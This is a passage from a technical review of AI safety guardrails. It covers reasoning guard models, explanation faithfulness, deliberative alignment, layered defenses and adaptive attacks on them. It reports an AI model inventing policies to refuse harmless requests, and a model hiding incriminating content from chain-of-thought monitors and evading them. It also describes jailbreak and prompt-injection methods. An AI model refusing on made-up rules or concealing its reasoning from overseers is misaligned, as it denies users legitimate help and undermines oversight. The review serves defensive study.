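then the reasoning can overturn a wrong first impression on at most a share ε of inputs. The argument depends on ε being small, and Na supports this with two measurements.

In the resampling test, generating the reasoning again changed the majority verdict on only 5.08 percent of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a later paper by Na, reports a rate of 7.8 percent for images and 2.5 percent for text.

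These results show that the exact wording of the reasoning rarely matters. They don't measure ε, because the guard reasons in every run. Suppose a guard's verdict before reasoning is wrong on 20 percent of inputs, and its reasoning always corrects the mistake. Resampling the reasoning would then change no verdicts, even though the reasoning had changed a fifth of them.

Comparing verdicts with and without reasoning comes closer to measuring ε. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned guard on the OpenAI Moderation set by 14.8 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 14.8 percent of the verdicts. When Capital One's AdaGuard chose to reason, its verdicts with and without reasoning differed in about 40 percent of cases. These numbers may overstate the effect, since a guard trained to reason first may do badly when it has to answer at once, and AdaGuard was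 supposed to reason mainly about hard cases. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the verdict is nearly always settled before the reasoning begins.

Na's other measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state. Na trained the probe on states from just before the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

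This shows that the model holds information about harmfulness early on, but not that it has already decided on a verdict. The average can also stay flat while individual scores rise and fall. A score of 0.67 is oddly low for the moment before the verdict, when guards of this kind are usually almost certain. In the later paper, 99.8 percent of the reasoning guard's verdict scores were practically 0 or 1. The probe may therefore be detecting how harmful the text seems in general rather than the verdict.

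In Chegini and colleagues' YouTube script example, the score for "unsafe" fell and then rose as the model reasoned, so the verdict was not fixed at the start, at least in that case.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of the reasoning and whether the verdict was correct. This is weak evidence that the reasoning is useless, because a guard may write more about harder items, and that difficulty could cancel out the benefit of longer reasoning. The paper also reports that the guard gave images only about 6 percent of its attention when it produced the verdict, while an even spread would have given them 47 percent. Na takes this as a sign that the guard makes little use of the picture. But a guard that had already described the picture in its reasoning would have less need to look at it again, in which case the low attention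 would mean that the verdict relied on the reasoning.

### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

A direct way to test whether the reasoning causes the verdict is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Islam and colleagues did this by swapping LR-Guard's hidden states between prompts of similar length. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct answer, but states from a prompt with the same label raised it on average. Mere disruption should have lowered confidence in both cases, so the hidden states do influence the verdict.

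LR-Guard rebuilds its human-readable explanation after the verdict and never feeds it back into the decision, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. Islam and colleagues measured how closely the explanations matched the reasoning of ARBITER, the teacher model, and found an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. One annotator also compared 100 examples and found that most preserved the teacher's reasoning. But this match shows only that LR-Guard can reproduce the reasons another model would have given.

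Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the model's answer. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models used hints to reach their answers but mentioned them in fewer than 20 percent of those cases. A guard might similarly flag a message because of its slang or dialect but mention only its content in the explanation. Reading the explanation wouldn't reveal this, but rewriting the message in standard English and running the guard again might.

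### Recognising harm and answering "safe"

Entailment is easier to test, but guards sometimes fail even this test. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures. In under-enforcement, the guard identifies a harmful risk in its reasoning but answers "safe". In over-enforcement, it reasons that the content is acceptable but answers "unsafe". Because there are only two possible labels, either the reasoning or the verdict must be wrong, so an operator can find some of the guard's mistakes without knowing the correct labels.

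The paper reports that both failures occur after ordinary training on written reasoning and that the new method reduces them, but its text gives no percentage for either. *Mind the GAP* looks for a similar failure in agents, which may write about a risk and then take the forbidden action. It detects these cases by searching the reasoning for set phrases about risk, so it will miss a risk that the agent words differently.

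Wang and colleagues use a language model as a judge to score each explanation from 1 to 10 on two questions. Policy grounding, G, measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly. Decision entailment, D, measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The combined score is

S = λG + (1 − λ)D

where λ sets the weight of each part. With equal weights, reasoning that scores 9 for grounding but only 2 for entailment gets 5.5, which looks mediocre rather than contradictory. To identify contradictions, the researchers therefore use D alone and count every score below a threshold.

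However, the judge's instructions wrongly treat it as a contradiction when the guard identifies high-risk words and then answers "unharmful". That answer is correct if, for example, the guard identifies the word "kill" in the question about a Python process and explains why it is harmless. The judge is also instructed to consider context, which may prevent some of these errors, but an operator who reuses the instructions should remove the rule about high-risk words.

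### Training the reasoning and verdict to agree

ConsisGuard's training starts with GuardReasoner's dataset. DeepSeek-R1 receives a safety policy, an item and its correct label, and writes reasoning to support the label. Supplying the label carries the usual risk that the reasoning is written to fit it. The researchers discard reasoning with a low combined score and fine-tune the guard on the rest.

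They then try to align the model's internal processes. Using a technique called causal tracing, they identify which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, matter most for writing the reasoning and which matter most for the verdict. The average activity of each group gives a vector, v_R for the reasoning and v_Y for the verdict. The same vectors from highly consistent examples, v_R* and v_Y*, serve as targets. The loss is

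L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The last term increases the loss when the two vectors drift apart. Suppose each vector is a single number and η is 1. The loss is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 if both are 1 above their targets, but 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 if one is 1 above and the other is 1 below.

The table shows the results for the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
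|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Without the filtered reasoning | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
| Without the internal alignment | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

The internal alignment raised consistency by about 0.3 points on each task, and F1 by 0.5 and 0.9 points. These gains are small, and the consistency scores may be inflated because the researchers used the same kind of score to select the training data. In a separate comparison, direct preference optimization, a much simpler method, produced more consistent outputs than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts), though its F1 was about one point lower. Wang and colleagues call this surface-level consistency because preference training aligned the internal vectors less.

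Better agreement between the reasoning and the verdict also doesn't mean that the reasoning has more influence on the verdict. A guard that always decided first and then wrote a good justification would get a perfect score for entailment. Na makes a similar point about GuardReasoner, whose training rewards reasoning that matches the verdict. Training for consistency makes contradictions rarer, but it can also remove a useful warning sign if the guard learns to write better justifications for its mistakes.

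### When the explanation persuades the annotators

Liu and colleagues tried to show that a guard's explanations are useful to people. Three annotators with master's degrees in technical subjects read GuardReasoner's verdicts and explanations as they relabelled its apparent errors. They agreed on 93.8 percent of cases, and a majority vote settled the rest. With the corrected labels, the largest guard's F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92.

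Reviewing only these apparent errors favors the guard and misses any item where the guard and the original label were both wrong. Other models' scores on the same corrected labels show how much this matters.

| Model | F1 on prompts, original labels | Corrected labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 89.92 | 8.83 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 80.76 | 86.91 | 6.15 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 | 83.80 | 6.12 |
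| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 78.00 | 81.28 | 3.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 69.37 | 0.90 |

Some of the corrections are probably right, since GPT-4o also gained more than three points. But GPT-4o isn't a fully independent check, because it wrote GuardReasoner's training explanations. Llama Guard 3 gained less than one point overall and lost two points on the OpenAI Moderation set.

The high agreement rate is also hard to interpret because all three annotators saw the same explanation, and a persuasive but wrong argument could have led them to the same mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the study is a "crude proxy for explainability". A better version would mix disputed items with items on which the guard and the label agreed, and would hide the explanation from half the annotators.

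### What people do with the reasons

Controlled studies suggest that good explanations save moderators a little time. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult.

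The general rule didn't change their speed. The highlighted words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the usual 18.14 seconds. Over 10,000 posts, that is about 3.7 hours. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either case, even on posts with wrong explanations. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the highlighted version, and 80 percent said they looked at the general rule only when in doubt.

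These explanations were mostly written by people, because the best available model would have been wrong about half the time. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately gave 10 percent of the posts wrong explanations and included another 10 percent that broke no rule. The results therefore show what a fairly accurate guard could achieve by pointing to specific words, but not that moderators would benefit from reading several paragraphs of reasoning, which could easily take longer than the 1.34 seconds saved.

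People with less experience are easier to mislead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 people recruited online checked factual claims under five conditions. AI explanations improved accuracy overall, but people given a wrong explanation did significantly worse than people who had no help.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different format would help. The 450 participants looked through a simulated social media feed, reported two illegal posts and chose the German legal provision each one broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The AI's advice was right on one post and wrong on the other.

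| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The single suggestion gives more correct choices overall only if

0.867p + 0.460(1 − p) > 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

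which means p has to be above about 86 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. The participants were also ordinary users, and professional moderators who know their policy well might not need the counterarguments. Neither format improved the quality of the reasons that participants wrote in their own reports.

A reasoning guard could easily provide arguments for both sides, as ARBITER already does, though Islam and colleagues didn't test whether this helps moderators.

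Explanations can sometimes help people reject a wrong answer. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI that was wrong on six of 30 questions. On hard mazes, highlighting the AI's path made people less likely to accept its mistakes, probably because following a marked path is much easier than solving the maze. Highlighted words in a post are also easy to check, but a moderator may trust a long argument about what a user may have intended because checking it is too much work.

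### What users are entitled to know

Users whose posts are removed also need reasons. In the European Union, Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give affected users a statement of reasons. According to *Article 17*, an online guide to the provision, the statement must explain what the service did and why, identify the facts it relied on, disclose any automated decision-making, and be in a language the user understands.

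None of this requires a chain of thought. The rule number from a label-only guard and the offending passage may supply most of what the statement needs. Na suggests that an operator can run such a guard on every message and generate a written explanation only when someone asks for one.

The facts relied on are the hardest part for an automated system to report, because they concern what actually led to the decision. Suppose a guard removes the photo of a gun because it blocks all guns, and the statement cites the threat in the caption. The removal may be justified, but the statement gives the wrong reason for it, and an appeal about the caption would miss the real problem. Human review can fix this if the reviewer makes a fresh decision based on the facts in the statement rather than simply approving the guard's explanation.

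A short statement that cites the rule and quotes the relevant words is better than a copy of the full reasoning because the user can understand and challenge it more easily. OpenAI warns that the full reasoning may contain language that doesn't reflect the policy, and showing it to users may also help attackers.

### A short audit

An operator can check a guard's explanations with a few hundred items from its own traffic.

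1. Draw items at random from both verdicts, including those that nobody has disputed. Looking only at disputed items would repeat the weakness of the relabelling study.
2. Hide the verdict and ask a reviewer which verdict the reasoning supports under the policy. Count under-enforcement and over-enforcement separately. Even if 300 items contain no contradictions, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.
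3. Check the facts in the reasoning against the item, and the rules against the policy. This catches invented facts and rules that don't exist.
4. Change the fact that supposedly decided the case and run the guard again. If it allowed an advertisement on the gardening forum because the seller was open about profiting, removing that admission should reverse the verdict. Choose items with only one decisive reason, since a post that breaks two rules should stay blocked when one violation is gone. Run the unchanged items again too, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
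5. Run the same items with reasoning turned off. If almost no verdicts change, the operator is paying for explanations and not for better decisions.
6. Give reviewers a mix of correct and incorrect verdicts, and show the guard's reasons for a random half. If the reviewers catch fewer of the guard's mistakes when they can read its reasons, have them decide first and read the reasons afterwards.

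## Training the answering model to reason about safety

Developers can train the answering model to reason about safety rules so that it writes better answers, whereas a guard can only stop harmful ones. The best-known method is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 and used for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1.

According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier models made mistakes partly because they had to respond immediately, even to difficult requests. They also had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples, as older moderation classifiers did. Some earlier methods used written rules to produce the labels but never gave those rules to the model being trained.

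### Moving the policy from the prompt into the model

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The method then has four steps.

1. Each training prompt has a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behavior. OpenAI adds the policy for that category to the model's input, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
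2. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the input and fine-tunes the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the user's prompt alone.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts without the policy, and the judge, which still has it, supplies the reward.

The third step makes the model learn the policy. Let p be the prompt, s the policy, c the reasoning and r the answer. The training loss is

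L = −E [ log P_θ(c, r | p) ]

where the examples come from the original model with the policy in view, P_base(c, r | p, s). Leaving the filtering aside, the loss for a given prompt equals

L = H + KL( P_base(· | p, s) ‖ P_θ(· | p) )

H is the randomness of the examples, which training can't change. KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and it reaches zero only when the trained model has the same output distribution without the policy as the original model had with it.

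Suppose a sentence in the reasoning cites a rule that permits a general account of car theft but no instructions. With the rule in the input, the original model might give that sentence a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Without the rule, the probability might be 0.0001, for a loss of 9.2. The model can reduce that loss only by storing the rule in its parameters and connecting it with requests about car theft. If the rule stayed in the input, the model could copy it and would have almost nothing to learn, since it wrote the examples itself.

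The model that writes these examples receives the rules but not the correct verdict, so it has to work out whether to comply. GuardReasoner's teacher only had to justify a known label. The method also doesn't require people to write example answers. The full paper on the method reports that fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point for safety reasoning and that reinforcement learning then refines that reasoning.

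### What changed between GPT-4o and o1

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. An automatic grader checked whether each model avoided unsafe answers to harmful requests and whether it complied with harmless ones.

| Test | What it counts | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | safe answers | 99 | 100 |
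| Challenging harmful requests | safe answers | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic WildChat conversations | safe answers | 94.5 | 98 |
| Standard harmless requests | requests answered | 91 | 93 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | requests answered | 92.4 | 94 |
| Harmful requests with images | safe answers | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with images | requests answered | 48 | 96 |

On the challenging requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.7 to 8 percent, and o1 did not achieve this by refusing more. It also answered about four more of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a much smaller gain. An earlier version, o1-preview, had answered 97.6 percent of these prompts, so over-refusal rose again before the final release.

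When requests included images, GPT-4o refused more than half of the harmless ones and o1 refused almost none, but the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1 percent with GPT-4o to 4 percent with o1. Most users would welcome that trade, but it means that OpenAI's description of o1 as better at both avoiding harmful answers and helping with harmless requests isn't quite true for requests with images.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning about the policy, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. Measuring that contribution would require comparing models trained from the same base model.

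A model that has memorized its rules can also recall one that doesn't exist. OpenAI had a GPT-4o monitor check 102,443 responses from o1-preview to artificial prompts. In 91 of them (under 0.1 percent), the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, it refused to write a study plan for a university application because it reasoned that this would be cheating. The monitor was looking for deception rather than over-refusal, so it may have missed other cases. A model with the written policy in its input could at least check whether the rule was there.

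### From refusing to answering safely

Reasoning about a safety policy doesn't help much if the policy uses the wrong criterion for refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model refused the prompt that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise. It had learned in training to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to fake.

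For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the deliberative alignment steps but changed the goal. The model now chooses between a full answer, a limited answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

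The models that assign the reward read only the prompt and the final answer, so the reward doesn't penalize bad reasoning that ends in a good answer. Safety Reasoner's training has the same weakness. But the reward also gives the model being trained no direct incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good to a grader.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. They also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In this pair, the new method improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on others. Both smaller models reason before they answer, so the experiment supports the new training goal but doesn't test whether reasoning improves safety.

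Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so a model could gain a point by refusing more constructively, without complying with more requests.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers as safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 in 32 percent. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Even so, an operator would probably not want to rely on a model alone if people judge one in ten of its answers to difficult requests to be unsafe.

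### The models of 2026

OpenAI tests its models without the surrounding filters, so the results measure the answering model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matches or beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all the main safety tests and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

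Such comparisons can favor the newer model. Attacker models wrote the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But Astra had both new robustness training and the ability to reason about policies, and the published results don't separate their effects.

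Outside researchers still find safety problems in advanced models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) lists harmful content, unsafe instructions and jailbreaks among the models' persistent weaknesses.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones about the same subjects, with more weight on refusals. The testers reach closed models through the developers' own services but run open models locally without safety classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. A closed model's score can therefore reflect the filters around it, so a higher score than an open model's doesn't show that it reasons better about safety. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, leaving out the disputed cases where reasoning about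 a detailed policy should be most useful.

### Versions for open models

Academic versions of deliberative alignment often use a strong reasoning model to teach a weaker one, whereas OpenAI's model learned from its own outputs. *STAR-1* (2025) otherwise stays close to OpenAI's method. Its developers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted instructions into these categories, producing 41,000 combinations of instruction, category and policy for DeepSeek-R1 to reason about. The final training set has only 1,000 examples.

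Other methods change the training examples or how the model learns from them. *Beyond SFT* (2025) describes SafeChain, Reasoning-to-Defend and SaRO, and *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) presents CADA.

| Method | Training material | How the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | the model's own reasoning with the policy in view | imitation, then reinforcement learning |
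| SafeChain | long chains of thought with safety annotations | imitation |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning | preferring the safe one |
| SaRO | chains of thought collected in advance | preference optimization |
| CADA | varied safety scenarios that the model generates | reinforcement learning on its own reasoning |

SafeChain is the simplest method, but it relies on imitation alone, which gives the model good reasoning to copy but no examples of what to avoid. Reasoning-to-Defend adds such examples by including unsafe chains. SaRO also compares better and worse reasoning, but its examples are fixed, so it can't correct new mistakes that appear as the model changes. Reinforcement learning can correct them because the model keeps producing new answers during training, though this takes more computation.

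*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, the paper on CADA, reports that learning from varied cases instead of a fixed list of rules generalizes better, makes models safer and reduces over-refusal on XSTest. This is plausible, since a case shows how a rule applies, which the rule's text may leave open. But cases are harder to maintain. A policy team can find and edit a rule that permits too much, but it may not know which of a thousand cases taught the model to be too permissive.

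### Unsafe answers that resemble the original model

Models can learn to reason about safety and still give unsafe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (April 2026) trained six small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on reasoning from seven teacher models. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't always produce safer students. Very small teachers badly damaged their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

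The researchers then had the students answer each harmful prompt eight times. On many of the prompts a student had failed, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The student had evidently learned the safe behavior but didn't produce it reliably.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before safety training. They gave both models the prompt and the student's answer, took each model's hidden state at the last token, and computed the cosine similarity of the two states, as LR-Guard's training does. The similarity was higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The researchers conclude that the unsafe answers are remnants of the original model that the training didn't remove.

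Their remedy needs no further training. The student writes eight answers, and the system returns the one with the lowest similarity. The table shows the average change compared with taking a single answer. The first three rows are attack success rates, and the last two are scores on mathematics and general knowledge.

| Test | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
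| DAN | −28.2 | −21.9 |
| WildJailbreak | −31.3 | −35.3 |
| StrongREJECT | −35.4 | −48.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −7.6 | −5.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −11.4 | −9.7 |

These are relative changes, so a reduction of 30 percent would lower an attack success rate from 40 percent to 28 percent. Picking one of the eight answers at random after fine-tuning made almost no difference, so the similarity does carry information about safety. Picking the answer the student was most certain about raised attack success by 46 to 87 percent, so confidence was a poor sign that the model was right, as it was with guards.

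The remedy is far from perfect at choosing among the eight answers. If each answer to a prompt had an independent 30 percent chance of being unsafe, a perfect selector would fail only when all eight were unsafe, which would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Writing eight answers also takes about eight times as much computation as writing one, and the system has to run the original model too.

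A drop of around 10 percent in general knowledge would be a serious problem for most products, although Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of general ability minimal. The drop may also be a sign that choosing the least similar answer simply favors refusals. The original models comply with many harmful requests, so an answer that complies will resemble theirs more than a refusal does. A test on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, such as those in XSTest, would help to settle this, but Pathmanathan and Huang measured only the two general scores.

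Its safety scores also depend heavily on one guard model, Llama Guard 3, which filtered the training examples, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and judged the final answers. If Llama Guard 3 consistently misses some kind of harm, the student can learn to produce that harm without losing reward, and the test won't reveal it.

The same study nevertheless contains good evidence that this kind of training helps. After training, the success rate of an attacker model that revised its prompts over eight rounds fell from 88 to 68 percent against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68 to 18 percent against a Qwen model with 7 billion. The study did not compare these models with versions trained on the answers alone. The results also may not carry over to models like o1, which are much more capable and learned from their own reasoning.

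### Choosing between the model and a guard

Many operators can't choose between the two approaches because they rent an answering model that they can't retrain. Those who can train one have to compare the approaches on several points.

Once the model has learned the policy, it no longer has to read the policy with every message. For a 500-token policy, that saves 500 million tokens per million messages. A model that already reasons about its answers can consider safety in the same process. But the answering model, which is usually larger than a guard, has to generate any extra reasoning tokens. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model, whereas one guard can serve several answering models.

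The answering model has the whole conversation, its instructions and the results of any tools it has used, whereas a guard has only what the operator sends it. But a separate system can collect information from several conversations. OpenAI uses one with Astra to combine warning signs, which helps when someone reveals a plan for violence or self-harm only gradually.

The answering model can clearly avoid over-refusal better than a guard that only passes or blocks whole answers, because it can leave out the dangerous part of an answer and keep the rest. Some systems reduce this problem by using the guard's verdict to choose a response. For example, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner sorts outputs into detailed categories that determine what happens next.

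The guard handles rule changes much better, since the operator can edit the policy it reads. A model that has learned its policy needs new training, and it may keep recalling the old rule. For instance, when OpenAI trained GPT-5, it switched from judging requests to judging the harm an answer could do.

An operator can also put a new rule in the answering model's instructions, but this used to be unreliable. When a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, o1 followed the developer in only 78 percent of tests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resists 99.99 percent of attempts to override its instructions, which makes this option much more practical. However, those tests measure whether the model obeys the right instruction, and it can still misread a complicated policy that it is trying to follow.

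OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users the company considers high-risk. This lets OpenAI change the model's behavior for one account without retraining, but only by using boundaries it prepared in advance.

### Using both, and when both fail

Operators use both a safety-trained answering model and a guard because each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Suppose the answering model gives harmful answers to 80 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the guard misses 20 percent of harmful answers in a standard test. If the guard does equally well on those 80, 16 get through. But those 80 are the hardest cases for the answering model. If they are also hard for the guard and it misses 60 percent, 48 get through. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* takes its title from this problem.

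Over-refusal, by contrast, is worse when the model and the guard reject different harmless requests. If the model refuses 60 of 1,000 harmless requests and the guard blocks 3 percent of the other 940, users lose 88 answers. If the guard blocked only requests the model had already refused, they would lose 60. OpenAI warns that Astra's additional checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

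The two layers are most likely to fail together when they have the same origin. A guard built from the answering model's base model may share its gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing what a financial "haircut" is. Two models that follow the same policy will both permit whatever that policy fails to prohibit. If a developer used a guard to reward the answering model during training, as Pathmanathan and Huang did with Llama Guard 3, the remaining harmful answers are likely to be ones the guard misses. Using the same guard in deployment would then add little protection.

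A guard that reads the answering model's reasoning may repeat its mistakes. If the model assumes without evidence that a user is a security professional, the guard may accept that assumption. The reasoning can still reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it, and OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning for this purpose. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A guard should therefore also judge the answer or action without the reasoning.

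A guard with a different base model and different training data should share fewer failures with the answering model, but an operator can also measure shared failures directly. The operator collects harmful answers that the answering model produced, has people confirm that they are harmful, and runs the guard on them. The guard's recall on those answers is a better measure of what it adds than its recall on a public test set.

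## Testing against attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets one particular defense and revises the attack based on how that defense responds. For example, someone who wants a forbidden answer can look at what the guard blocked, change the request and try again. Testing the guard on a collection of past harmful answers doesn't capture this, because the collection doesn't change in response to what the guard blocks.

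### The limits of a fixed test

Let x₁ to xₙ be harmful requests, and let m(x) be 1 if the guard misses x and 0 if it flags it. A fixed test measures the average

A_fixed = (1/n) Σ m(xᵢ)

An adaptive attacker needs only one version of a request to get through. If T contains all the rewordings that the attacker can find in the available time, the relevant number is

A_adaptive = (1/n) Σ max m(t(xᵢ)), over all t in T

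The maximum is 1 as soon as a single rewording works.

Suppose a test contains 100 requests in five versions each, and the guard misses 25 of the 500 items. If the misses are all five versions of five requests, an attacker who can try every version succeeds on 5 of the 100 requests. If each miss belongs to a different request, the attacker succeeds on 25. The miss rate is 5 percent in both cases, and real attackers also write versions that no test set contains.

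An attacker can get past a strong guard just by trying repeatedly. If each try has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a guard with 99 percent recall, p is 1 percent and the chance reaches 63 percent after 100 tries, so an attacker may get through within an afternoon. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better still.

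Training on known attacks gives limited protection. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares it to whack-a-mole, because developers can't list in advance every change an attacker might make. In tests, adaptive attacks have defeated many published defenses, including ones that rely on reasoning.

### What the attacker sees, tries and wants

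A robustness score means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

In many products, an attacker sees only whether the request was answered. Other products also show a reason or a score, which helps the attacker tell whether a change to the prompt worked better. Guards such as GuardReasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard can be downloaded, so an attacker can practice on a private copy, where the operator can't count or limit the attempts. The attacker may still have to guess the product's policy and threshold.

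An attacker's budget can be measured in messages, hours of work or money. Operators can partly control it by suspending accounts that keep triggering the guard.

An attack's success is harder to define, because a message that gets past the guard doesn't always produce a useful answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much two attacks reduced the answering model's abilities. Both attacks were of a kind that had beaten an earlier Anthropic defense. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, but it scored 32.3 and 49 percent under the two attacks.

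Their tests therefore used a strict definition of a high-risk vulnerability. Red-teamers (people who attack a system on its developer's behalf) had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a grading list as an unprotected model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

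A loose definition can also make a guard look worse than it is. When Kang and Li tested R²-Guard against two AI attackers that revise their prompts, it flagged fewer of the prompts. They explain that some of the revised prompts had become less harmful, in which case letting them through was not clearly a mistake.

### Longer reasoning in answering models

The best-known evidence that reasoning helps against attackers comes from tests of models that answer users, not guard models. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, without giving the models extra training against the attacks.

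Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with any text. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. As the models reasoned longer, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero. These included attacks by another AI model that made up to 25 attempts and received feedback after each one. In a few cases the success rate rose at first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't work out what the attacker wanted it to do.

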